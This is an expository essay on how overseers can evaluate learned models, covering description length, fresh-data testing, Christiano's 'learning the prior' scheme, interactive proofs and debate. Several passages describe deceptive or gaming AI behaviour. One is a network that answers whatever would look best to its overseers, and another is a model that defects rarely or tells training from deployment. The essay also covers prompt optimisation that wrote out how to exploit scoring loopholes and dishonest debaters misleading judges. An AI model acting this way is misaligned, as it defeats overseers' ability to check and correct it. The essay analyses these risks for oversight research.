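Neural networks can memorise their training data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites earlier work in which image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on training images with randomly assigned labels. Blier and Ollivier use a counting argument to prove that such labels are incompressible. With probability at least $1-2^{-\delta}$, no program can encode $n$ random labels from $K$ classes in fewer than $n\log_2 K-\delta-1$ bits. For random labels on 60,000 handwritten digits, the chance that any method saves more than 21 bits out of 199,000 is less than one in a million. They also trained a network on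 such digits with a method that counts the bits stored in the weights. With the true labels, the total description length was shorter than under random guessing, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total was the same as under random guessing, and the weights stored no information.

### Testing on fresh data

An overseer can avoid this calculation by freezing M and testing it on new days. The hypothesis "the program that this training run returned is right nine days in ten" takes few bits to state, because it identifies M by where it came from instead of spelling it out. Its prior therefore depends on how often training runs of this kind work, not on the length of M. If the overseer sets this prior at one in a thousand, then 90 hits on a hundred fresh, independent days raise the odds in favor of the hypothesis over a coin flip to about 10¹³ to 1. A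 hundred days are thus enough for the billion-bit model, which would have needed 5.2 million years of data under the earlier calculation. About 400 days are enough to measure a hit rate near 90% to within three percentage points.

Data are no longer fresh once developers use them to choose between models. If developers try a thousand models on the same hundred days and report the best, the selection removes 10 of the 53 bits of evidence. If they do this ten times, each time building a thousand new models based on the previous best, the selection can remove up to 100 bits. That is more than the record held, so it no longer proves anything.

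The fresh test needs little data because it supports only the claim that M predicts well on days like these, not the claim that its internal humidity figure is right. Once the overseer knows the hit rate, further days of rain and sun are equally probable whether or not that figure tracks humidity, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that it does don't change.

### Does prediction count for more than accommodation?

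Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. The second case is called accommodation, and the view that prediction counts for more is called predictivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it looks real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that these grounds strengthen the hypothesis, so a mere guess gains no support from being made first.

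Some predictivists say that data used in building a theory give it no support at all. Ronald Giere argued that these data never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered that the theory's content is fixed and the experiment could have come out differently. In his counterexample, someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and hypothesizes that the fraction of black tickets in the urn is roughly the fraction drawn. The data used to build this hypothesis also support it very well.

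Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends a milder predictivism with two cases. In the first, a subject watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads them back, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. In the second, a subject writes down 100 results beforehand, ending in heads, and the first 99 tosses match. The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and near one in the second. His Bayesian explanation is that reading back the tosses is equally easy with or without a reliable method of prediction, while a guesser would get 99 tosses right only once in $2^{99}$ tries. Even if an overseer starts with odds of a million to one against the subject having such a method, the 99 matches raise the odds to about 6 × 10²³ to 1 in favour.

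Maher thinks the history of chemistry shows the same pattern. Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 covered 62 elements and predicted three more. Chemists were sceptical until the first was found, and after the second they expected the third. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, so Maher concludes that it was the method's success that impressed them. On his account, prediction adds nothing if one is already sure that the method is reliable or sure that it is random. Prediction can even count against a hypothesis in contrived cases, such as when an experimenter asks for a read-back only if the 100th toss was heads.

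*State of the field*, an essay on novel prediction, observes that it seems natural to say that scientists who misrepresent how they reached a theory are claiming more support than they have. That description makes sense only if accommodation gives less support than prediction.

Description length explains most of these judgements without treating the date as important in itself. Howson's urn hypothesis has one adjustable number, and stating it as precisely as a thousand draws warrant takes about 5 bits. The sequence that Maher's first subject recites takes about a hundred bits to state and accounts for 99 tosses, but an equally short sequence that ends in tails instead fits those tosses just as well. An overseer who knew a learned model's description length could count the training data in full as evidence and subtract that length. The overseer of a neural network rarely knows this length,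 and can't tell from the training score alone how much of the score is luck. Whewell's preference is then sound practice, because a fresh test doesn't require an estimate of the model's complexity.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The obvious estimate of a network's description length is the size of its file. A million weights at 32 bits each make 32 million bits. But this is only an upper limit, because most of those digits may make no difference to any prediction. (The number of weights can mislead in the other direction as well, since a single weight written to a million binary digits could hold a million-bit table.)

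The physicist David MacKay's Occam factor shows how the precision of the weights enters the Bayesian calculation. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, derive it from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data $\mathcal{D}$ when someone draws the weights $w$ at random from their prior. If the posterior is concentrated around the best weights $\hat w$, then

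$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M})=\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw\;\approx\;p(\mathcal{D}\mid\hat w)\times\frac{\sigma_{w\mid\mathcal{D}}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole family of networks, one for each setting of the weights. The last fraction is the Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Suppose a weight could lie anywhere in a range of 10, and the data confine it to a range of 0.1. The factor is then 1/100, a penalty of 6.6 bits. If the data confine the weight only to a range of 5, the penalty is one bit. A weight that affects nothing adds no penalty, although the file still stores 32 bits for it.

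Blier and Ollivier found a way to get far below the file size without working out any of these widths. In prequential coding, Alice knows the labels of a set of images and wants to send them to Bob, who has only the images. They agree beforehand on a network, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels at the cost of random guessing. Both of them train on those labels, and she uses the resulting network's predictions to encode the next block, and so on. At the end Bob can reproduce the trained network exactly, although Alice never sent a weight. These are the numbers of bits for two standard sets of images:

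| Method | 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Sending the weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Prequential coding | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The networks behind the last row classified 99.5% and 93.3% of test images correctly. So a very large network can still compress its data even when its own description is counted, as M did from day 1,883. But the code length leaves out the network design and the training procedure, which Alice and Bob are assumed to have already. In effect, the training procedure is the language in which networks are described, and the code is short only for networks that this procedure finds easily.

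The number of bits needed to describe a trained network can be estimated as the prequential code length of the labels minus their code length under the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) identifies this difference with the area between the training loss curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same difference for language models and calls it practically useful but not rigorous.

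Yang and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing proof. They call the difference the regret, and show that on average it is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the same procedure would produce if the labels varied. Their proof assumes that the trained network gives its labels at least as much probability as one could assign to them from knowing only the inputs and the final weights. Nobody can check this directly for a real network, so they tested the consequences. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier measure of the information in the weights. On a harder set of images, three of 99 networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on description length because description length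 is never negative. All three had barely fitted their training data.

That correlation is less surprising given that Alice encodes each block before the network has trained on it, which makes every term in the prequential sum a small test on fresh data. The number of bits also doesn't show what they mean, so an overseer could know that a network holds 45,000 bits about its data without knowing whether any of them represent humidity. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that its related measure concerns predictive compression, not semantic information or information in the model's representations.

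### What compression guarantees about new cases

The marginal likelihood can also be written as a product of predictive probabilities, each calculated after learning from all the earlier data. Lotfi and colleagues show why it can still be a poor guide to how well a trained model will predict new data. Suppose rain forecaster A is right 80% of the time from the start, with an average log loss of 0.72 bits a day. Forecaster B does worse than a coin flip for the first 200 days, averaging 1.5 bits a day, and is then right 90% of the time. After 500 days, A's log marginal likelihood is 80 bits higher, but B is more likely to be right about tomorrow's rain.

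Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the marginal likelihood is good for testing hypotheses fixed in advance, such as general relativity against its rivals on the orbit of Mercury. It is only loosely related to which trained model will predict best, and for some neural networks they found that a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions. It can also overfit if the search includes priors that already concentrate on one overfitted solution. As a partial remedy, they drop the early terms of the product. Without the first 200 days, B leads by 76 bits. The shortened product can still overfit if people use it to tune the model.

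Generalisation bounds address future performance directly. The simplest, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, take as their starting point, applies to $m$ independent cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis $h$ satisfies

$$\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\;\le\;\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h)+\log 1/\delta}{2m}},$$

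where $P(h)$ is the prior, $\Delta$ is the range of the loss and the logarithms are natural. For the 1,000-bit rain model, $\log 1/P(h)$ is 693. To guarantee with 99% confidence that its future hit rate is no more than three points below its training hit rate, the overseer needs about 388,000 days. If M was fixed before the days began, the 693 disappears and 2,600 days are enough. (The formula is cruder than the calculation that gave 400.) The 1,883 days were only enough to draw level with a coin, while this bound has to hold whatever the weather is really like.

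Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper bound for language models, whose tokens are not independent. They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their worked example, with 3 bits per parameter, the bound allows the expected loss to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound therefore guarantees that the model predicts better than random guessing, but it is loose, because researchers usually observe a gap that is tiny compared with the training loss.

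They also used the prequential method to estimate the information in the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model ten times as large held about three times as much information. At these sizes, though, the prequential estimate was higher than the size of the model stored at 4 bits per parameter, and they expect it to become the lower of the two only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. By either measure, the models contain hundreds of millions of bits or more, and the bounds work because the training text is longer still.

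The bound covers the average next-token loss in contexts from the training data. Finzi and colleagues point out that it does not show how well a model does on whole sequences, and that the quality of the model's generated text may matter more than its loss on natural text. The bound also gives an overseer no guarantee about the model's answers about situations unlike those in the training data, however many tokens the model was trained on.

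## How an overseer can compute the two probabilities

An overseer who sets the prior by description length ignores what they know about the weather. A rule that forecasts rain from humidity may be as short as one that forecasts it from the day of the week, but anyone would find the humidity rule far more plausible. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (July 2020) proposes using such human judgements as the prior. It also gets the likelihood from human judgement, even when the record holds billions of observations.

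Christiano starts with a record D of past questions and their answers, and a set D* of new questions, which may be of a different kind. The usual method is to train a network on D and run it on D*. He objects that this relies on a "somewhat strange prior". Training may favour the network with the smallest weights, or the one the optimiser reaches most easily, and neither property has much to do with what a thoughtful person would believe after studying D. He considers this a safety problem, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition from a research training programme, explains why. Where nobody can check the answers, a network may give whatever answer would look best to its overseers. Such a network fits the checkable questions as well as an accurate one, and it may be simpler.

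If D were small, a person could read it, learn from it and answer the new questions. Nobody can do this with billions of examples, so Christiano introduces a background model Z, which might be a few pages of forecasting methods, general assumptions and estimated quantities. A person who hasn't seen D can then answer each question by assuming that Z is true.

### The procedure

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, describes a simplified version step by step in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

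| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| People judge how plausible various background models are | Many candidate texts Z | A network that estimates log Prior(Z) for any text |
| People judge how probable past answers are if Z is true | A question x and answer y from D, and a text Z | A network that estimates log P(y given x and Z) |
| A computer searches for the best text | Both networks and all of D | Z*, the text with the highest score |
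| People answer new questions with Z* in hand | A random sample of D* | Human probabilities for those answers |
| A network learns to imitate these answers | The sample and the human probabilities | A network that answers the rest of D* |

The score in the third step is

$$\text{score}(Z)=\log_2\text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log_2 P(y\mid x,Z).$$

The difference between two texts' scores is the logarithm of the posterior odds between them, in bits. In the comments, Christiano compares the human to a programming language and Z to a program in it, so the overseer's judgement takes the place of the fixed language used to measure description lengths.

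Scoring one Z against a billion past observations requires a billion judgements, which would take one person about 1,900 years without a break at a minute each. But each judgement concerns only Z and a single observation, so people can judge 10,000 randomly chosen observations in about 170 hours, and a network trained to imitate them can judge the rest. A computer then adds up the results. The question x has to include the weather of the preceding days, because a person who sees each day alone would again count a five-day spell of weather five times.

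People also find it hard to give a probability for a page of text. Barnes would instead ask them which of two texts, or which of two answers, is more plausible, and train the networks on their choices. Christiano suggests asking for the ratio of two priors, which is enough because the search only compares scores. A choice gives less information than a ratio, because someone would choose the same text whether they thought it was four times or a million times as plausible as the other. In the score, the first preference should count for 2 bits and the second for about 20.

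### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs. The people who will do the labelling know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like. Every husky in the training set D happens to be standing on snow, while in the new set some of the huskies are on grass. Consider two candidate background models:

- A: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf.
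- B: a photograph with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky.

Suppose D has 1,000 photographs, and no other breed appears on snow. People give each correct label a probability of 0.98 whether they assume A or B. The log likelihood is then about −29 bits for both, so only the priors can separate them. If people give A a prior of 1 in 128 (−7 bits) and B a prior of one in a million (−20 bits), A scores −36 and B scores −49. The posterior odds favour A by 13 bits, or about 8,000 to 1. A prior based on description length would rate the two roughly equally, since each is one short sentence. Barnes thinks that a neural network's own prior probably doesn't favour A either.

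Data can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose D also includes ten malamutes on grass. Malamutes look like huskies, so a person who assumes A gives each correct label a probability of only 0.3. This lowers A's score by about 17 bits, and B now leads by 4. The search could then try a longer text that adds to A the fact that malamutes are heavier and have brown eyes. If the addition lowers the prior by 4 bits and brings the probabilities back to 0.98, the new text beats B by 9 bits, or about 500 to 1. The scheme therefore depends on the search finding the better text.

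People prefer A because they know that the name of a breed refers to the dog, not the ground under it. D contains no evidence for this, since every husky in it fits both rules. The labels for huskies on grass will therefore be only as good as the human prior. That prior is very good for dogs, but Barnes doubts whether people could follow instructions about how proteins fold, let alone judge which of them are plausible. Even one labelled photograph of a husky on grass would be direct evidence about which rule is right.

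Barnes points out that nobody would need the scheme for dogs, because the labellers could use a guide to the breeds or look through D and make their own notes. It's also hard to search over long texts, and people may recognise a breed better from a few pictures than from any description, so she considers an annotated neural network as an alternative form of Z.

### What the networks have to generalise

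A person handles the difficult step, generalizing from snow to grass, by reading Z* and looking at the photograph. The networks only interpolate between human judgements. People label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained on those labels then labels the rest. The sample and the remainder are IID (independent and identically distributed), so developers can hold back some of the human labels, measure the network's error rate on them, and use it as a fair estimate of the error rate on the rest. Christiano told a commenter that, for the same reason, developers should train one network on judgements about both D and D*, or a separate network for each, rather than train a network on D alone and then run it on D*.

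The search looks for high scores, so it tends to find texts that the networks overrate. If the prior network overrates one text in 100,000 by 30 bits, a search through a million texts will find about ten of these. In the simplified procedure, people therefore keep judging the current candidates while the search runs, and developers keep retraining the networks on those judgements.

One commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that Z might include patterns that affect the network but mean nothing to a person. Christiano replied that Z is useful only for helping a human predict, and that the network is trained to match whatever the human would say. This is a good answer if the network imitates the human perfectly, but real networks don't. Another commenter asked whether an image classifier made this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool it), and Christiano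 said yes.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that training could miss rare failures. Suppose people answer N questions for training, and the network then answers 10N more from the same pool. If the network gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the overseer gets only "a bound on average quality" and needs some other remedy for failures too rare to appear in training. But he argued that, without the scheme, the overseer couldn't even tell whether a given answer was good or bad. Even effective adversarial training wouldn't help then, because it searches for inputs on which a network fails, and somebody has to recognise the failures. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, sided with Kokotajlo, writing that with finite data, training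 can still find a deceptive model that defects some percentage of the time.

Christiano's reply seems right about what the scheme adds, but Kokotajlo's network would still go undetected. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real data never come from a fixed abstract distribution. The network sees its training sample before it answers its last questions, and it might learn to tell the two apart.

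### One best guess or a full posterior

Christiano meant Z to represent a full posterior. In his example, Z might state that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects, is uniform between 2 and 3. The prior term in the score then penalizes Z for how far it has moved from the human's prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* instead uses a single best guess, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and says it is hard to see how the published descriptions could yield anything else. Barnes, however, has said that Christiano never intended a MAP estimate.

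A score of the right form does lead to the full posterior. Let $p(h)$ be the human's prior for hypothesis $h$, and $q(h)$ the probability that Z gives it. Then

$$\sum_h q(h)\log_2 P(D\mid h)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

is highest when $q$ is exactly the posterior. The first term takes the log probability of the whole record under each hypothesis and then averages. A person who reads an uncertain Z and judges one observation at a time averages the probabilities before anyone takes a logarithm, and this can give a very different result.

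Suppose it rained on 60 of 100 days. One hypothesis gives every day a 90% chance of rain, and the other gives it a 10% chance. Starting from even priors, the true posterior favours the 90% hypothesis by 63 bits. The day-by-day score is highest for a Z that favours it by only about 5 to 3, because a person with this Z forecasts rain at 60%. These forecasts are better than the true posterior's because both hypotheses are false, but the odds in Z don't measure how strongly the record supports either hypothesis.

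A single best guess is easier to read, and in the husky example it loses almost nothing because A leads by 13 bits. If A led by only one bit, its posterior probability would be two thirds. Suppose people who assume A give a wolf-like dog on grass a 95% chance of being a husky, and people who assume B give it 2%. Averaging over the posterior gives 64%, while an overseer who had kept only A would say 95%. The search also doesn't add up the posterior probability of the other texts, including those it never tried, so finding the best text doesn't show that it is probably true.

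### What researchers have built

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the whole scheme, though some projects resemble parts of it. In a 2021 podcast interview, Barnes said they had nothing in mind that seemed like it would work, only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) translates hypotheses written in ordinary language into Python code to compute their likelihoods. The researchers fitted the prior to human judgements without asking people to write hypotheses. This method gives both probabilities an overseer needs, but for small concept-learning tasks rather than a large record about the world.

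*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that lead a language model to give a particular answer. Methods that only maximize the answer's probability consistently produce unintelligible strings of tokens. Treating the search as Bayesian inference over prompts produced prompts that were both effective and readable. Searching for Z using only the likelihood term would risk producing the same kind of gibberish.

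The most similar work is probably *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. In it, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, and the developers keep the versions that earn the most reward. The system therefore stores what it learns in readable text instead of in the weights. The researchers chose tasks whose scoring had loopholes, and the resulting instructions described in plain language how to exploit them. According to MATS, a research training programme, deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and preserved its legitimate gains. A reader commented on the "big similarities to imitative generalization". One difference is that the developers keep or discard each text based on its reward, without anyone first judging how plausible or acceptable it is, so instructions to cheat can survive the search.

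### Checking a random sample

Suppose a score relies on a million judgements by a network, and an overseer wants to know whether people would have judged the same way. The overseer can pick 1,000 of the judgements at random and have people check each one carefully. If the true discrepancy rate is $p$, the chance of finding no discrepancies is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is above about 0.3%. So if people find none, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. That still allows about 3,000 discrepancies in the million judgements. To bound the rate at one in a million, people would need to make about three million checks without finding a discrepancy, which is more than the number of judgements.

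The computed likelihood can be inaccurate even when the network's error rate is low, because a single wrong judgement can change the total greatly. Suppose Z gives one past observation a probability of $10^{-12}$. This should lower Z's log-likelihood by 40 bits, three times the lead that A had over B. If the network wrongly puts the probability at one half, the log-likelihood falls by only 1 bit. A sample of 1,000 has one chance in a thousand of including that observation, so the overseer will almost certainly miss the error.

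With 3,000 such errors, the score could be wrong by nearly 120,000 bits. The overseer can limit this error by deciding in advance that every forecast must give each outcome a probability of at least one in a thousand. Each error can then hide at most 10 bits, so 3,000 errors hide at most 30,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per observation. The score is then accurate enough to recognise a model that beats its rival by 0.1 bits per observation. But an observation that should rule out Z now also counts against it by only 10 bits.

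*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) relies on the same kind of tolerance to estimate how training examples affect a model. An untrusted party does most of the computation, and a verifier repeats a small random part of it. This works because a limited number of undetected errors provably can't change the final estimate by much. Without a minimum probability, even a few undetected errors could change a sum of log likelihoods by a large amount.

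### When checking a model takes less data than learning one

A random sample can show how often M is right, but not whether some other model would have done better. The overseer needs to know this too, because the strength of the evidence for M depends on how well the best alternative models predict. Shafer illustrates the problem in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, an MIT lecture from March 2026. A seller offers a model for a million dollars and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can easily check that figure, but can't tell from it whether 80% is close to the best achievable accuracy or far below it.

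Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study when a verifier can use an untrusted prover's help to obtain a model whose error rate is within ε of the best in some class of models. In a valid protocol, whatever distribution the cases come from, an honest prover must nearly always convince the verifier. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a model outside that margin.

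If the verifier already knows that the class contains a perfect model, it can check a model with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh cases, however large the class. Learning a model takes at least about $d/\varepsilon$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible pattern. Since $d$ can be arbitrarily large, learning can take arbitrarily many times more cases than checking.

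Without that knowledge, the verifier needs evidence about the best model in the class, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how a prover can supply it for some classes. Suppose the class contains every rule that forecasts rain when humidity is above some threshold. Suppose also that 10% of all days are rainy with humidity below 40%, and another 10% are dry with humidity above 60%. A threshold below 40% gets all of those dry days wrong, a threshold above 60% gets all of those rainy days wrong, and a threshold in between gets both groups wrong, so every rule in the class has an error rate of at least 10%. The prover only has to name the two groups of days, and the verifier can confirm their sizes with a modest sample. If the seller's rule is wrong on 12% of days, no threshold rule can be more than two percentage points better. For a Bayesian overseer, this limits how probable the record can be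 under any rival in the class.

For models made of $d$ such thresholds side by side, the verifier needs about $\sqrt{d}$ cases, while learning needs about $d$. With 10,000 thresholds, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is weaker, because the accepted model's error may be up to twice the lowest error in the class, plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes about as many cases as learning. In their example, every correct label is "yes", but each model labels half of the possible cases "no". The best model is the one that labels the rarest cases "no", so the verifier has to learn which cases are rare to identify it.

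The saving also has a general limit. As Shafer explains, he and Saachi Mutreja proved in 2023 that the verifier needs at least about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random cases for any class. If a large network design had a VC dimension of $10^{12}$, an overseer would need at least about $10^{10}$ cases to come within one percentage point of the best network.

A prover can also help a verifier who has only random cases. Some classes of functions seem to be learnable only by someone who can choose which questions to ask, so Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover answer the chosen questions. The verifier mixes in some questions whose answers it already knows, so a prover who lies is likely to get one of these wrong. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026)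 relates the problem to testing whether a sample comes from a given distribution.

Two competing provers can do much more than one. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who has to choose the better of two models of how proteins interact, when every check requires an expensive laboratory experiment. Each prover reports what both models predict and what the true results are. If the provers disagree about a value, the researcher checks it and from then on believes the prover who was right. In the basic setting, where every case counts equally and each answer is either right or wrong, the researcher does a single experiment and chooses a model whose error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a small fraction of that rate.

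This addresses the weakness of random sampling, because the provers can direct the researcher to the cases where the two models differ, even if these are extremely rare. With only random labelled cases, the researcher would need at least a million to detect a difference that occurs in one case in a million. But the guarantee assumes that one of the provers is honest, and in general the provers may need an exponential amount of computation. The basic result also counts errors instead of adding up bits, so a 40-bit mistake counts the same as any other.

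*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the conversation with a certificate, which a developer publishes with the model and anyone can check against their own data. The method applies to algorithms that make a long series of statistical queries about the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, has this form. The certificate lists the queries and their answers. With $k$ queries, the number of cases needed grows like $\sqrt{k}$ for the best learning methods and like $\log k$ for a verifier. For a million queries, $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000 and $\log k$ is about 14, and both are multiplied by the same factor for precision. The verifier needs fewer cases because the queries are already listed, so one sample can test all of them together.

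If the certificate passes, the model is valid for the user's data even if the developer trained it on data from elsewhere. An overseer who wants to use the rain forecaster in the mountains could test its certificate on a modest number of mountain days. The forecaster might well fail, because Ngo and Kim's guarantee that an honest certificate will pass applies only if the two sources of data are the same. Passing would show that its forecasts are as good in the mountains as the training method is supposed to make them.

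All of these results are theorems, and nobody appears to have tried such a protocol on a large neural network. Ngo and Kim's method would also take a lot of computation at that scale. It saves data, but the verifier still has to simulate the original training algorithm, which takes about as long as running it.

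## Models too large for the overseer to follow

In Barnes's dog example, each candidate background model was one sentence long, so a person could judge all of it. A background model that captures everything a large network has learned would be much longer. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano expects that the text could be many orders of magnitude larger than the network. How much the length matters depends on what the overseer needs to do.

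Running M is the easy part, because a computer can do it. If two debaters dispute the result, they can repeatedly halve the run to narrow the dispute to a single step, which takes about 40 rounds even for a trillion steps. Both debaters can run M themselves, so the honest one always knows which half contains the error.

Using Z to make one prediction is harder, but usually only a small part of Z is relevant. Christiano imagines Z as a library. Two AI systems debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages from it. For a photograph of a fluffy dog, they would quote the descriptions of fluffy dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering a question after a few hours with Wikipedia. If one debater leaves out an important passage, the other can quote it. The method would work poorly only if the prediction depended on thousands of passages at once.

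Judging the prior of Z is the hardest part, because the overseer can't leave anything out. The prior is the probability that everything in Z is true, so one certainly false sentence anywhere in the library reduces it to zero. Even an overseer who had judged every sentence correctly would not yet know the prior of the whole. Description length avoids this difficulty, because a computer can count the bits however long Z is.

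### Plausible claims in an implausible whole

Suppose Z consists of 1,000 claims, and the overseer gives each a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, then

$$P(Z)=0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004.$$

Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.99. If the claims are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all follow from one theory, then P(Z), the probability that all of them are true, is 0.99. P(Z) can also be zero. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but they can't all lose. So the overseer can have the right probability for every claim and still not know whether P(Z) is 0, 0.99 or something in between.

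The score of this Z falls by 14.5 bits if its claims are independent, but by only 0.0145 bits if they are completely dependent. A mistake about dependence could therefore reverse a result like the one in the husky example, where rule A led rule B by 13 bits. With 100,000 claims, the difference grows to 1,450 bits. A long record can outweigh even this if one model predicts better than the other. But if both fit the record equally well, as A and B did, a mistake about dependence could determine which one scores higher.

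*Learning the smooth prior*, a set of notes that Irving wrote in January 2021 and Hubinger published in April 2022, explains why dependence between statements is so hard to work out. Irving starts with four nearly identical sentences, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf", and assumes each has a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they make almost the same claim. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the probability that all the sentences are true to about 0.8.

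A person can manage five sentences, but a network that generates statements can usually interpolate between any two statements, changing the husky sentence into the tomato sentence in many small steps. Neighbouring sentences mean nearly the same thing, the first and last are independent, and there is no point where one topic stops and the other starts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues produced chains like this with a language model, and nearly all the intermediate sentences were grammatical. An overseer therefore can't sort the statements into separate topics and multiply one probability per topic. The overseer also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, because the network can keep producing paraphrases.

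Some of Bowman's chains included a sentence followed directly by its opposite, such as "i can't do it" and "i can do it". If Z includes both as claims, P(Z) is zero. Irving suggests attaching a probability to each statement. This would avoid the problem but make P(Z) harder to define.

Irving hoped that one could calculate P(Z) from the joint probabilities of small groups of statements, at most $n$ in each, though he couldn't say how. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't possible in general. In a slightly altered version of the example, someone claims that the roll was 1 or 2, that it was 1 or 3, and that it was 2 or 3. Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and the probability that both claims in any pair are true is 1/4, but the three can't all be true. If the last claim is changed to "1 or 4", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same,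 but the probability that all three are true is now 1/4.

Checking larger groups of claims doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, and Z contains the claims that each toss came up heads and that the number of heads was odd. Any 20 of these 21 claims are independent, and each has a probability of one half, but all 21 can't be true. Replacing "odd" with "even" changes nothing about any group of 20, but all 21 claims are then true about once in a million times.

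Patterns this neat are probably rare in ordinary knowledge. But people usually judge a complicated body of claims by choosing a few statements whose connections they can think through. Irving points out that a dishonest debater could choose those statements for them. For instance, the debater could pick claims that seem independent but aren't, making a good Z look far less probable than it is.

### Generating Z on demand

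Because Z might be too long to write down, Christiano suggests in *Learning the prior* training a second network, M_Z, to generate any part of it on request. In the simplest version, M_Z takes a number $i$ and returns the $i$th word of Z. Christiano doubts that flat text would work and prefers a tree, in which Z leads to several slightly simpler objects, each of those leads to simpler ones, and so on down to passages that a person can read. If every object leads to ten others, a reader can reach any of a trillion passages in twelve steps, and M_Z only has to unpack one step at a time.

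Searching for the best Z is still a problem, because nobody can edit and rescore trillion-word texts one at a time. Christiano proposed a compact latent space, in which a short list of numbers $z$ determines an entire implicit Z. Developers would use amplification to train M_Z to imitate how a very capable team explores hypotheses. They would also train networks to estimate the prior and the likelihood directly from $z$, and a computer would then search for the $z$ with the highest score. Christiano hoped this search would be easier than a search over neural networks. The selected $z$ would be unreadable, and people could read the background model only through M_Z.

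These proposals make it possible to store, search and quote a very large Z, but they don't show how to find P(Z). People can't judge a Z the size of a library the way they judge a short text, so amplification or debate would have to produce the judgements that the prior network imitates.

M_Z might also give inconsistent answers in different conversations. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (it responds readily to prices), while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A network could defend each policy in a separate conversation and change its answer about supply to suit. Cross-examination exposes this when both policies come up in the same debate. Hubinger would also let a debater cite what the opponent would have answered to a different question. He acknowledges that some inconsistencies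 may involve too many answers to summarise for a human.

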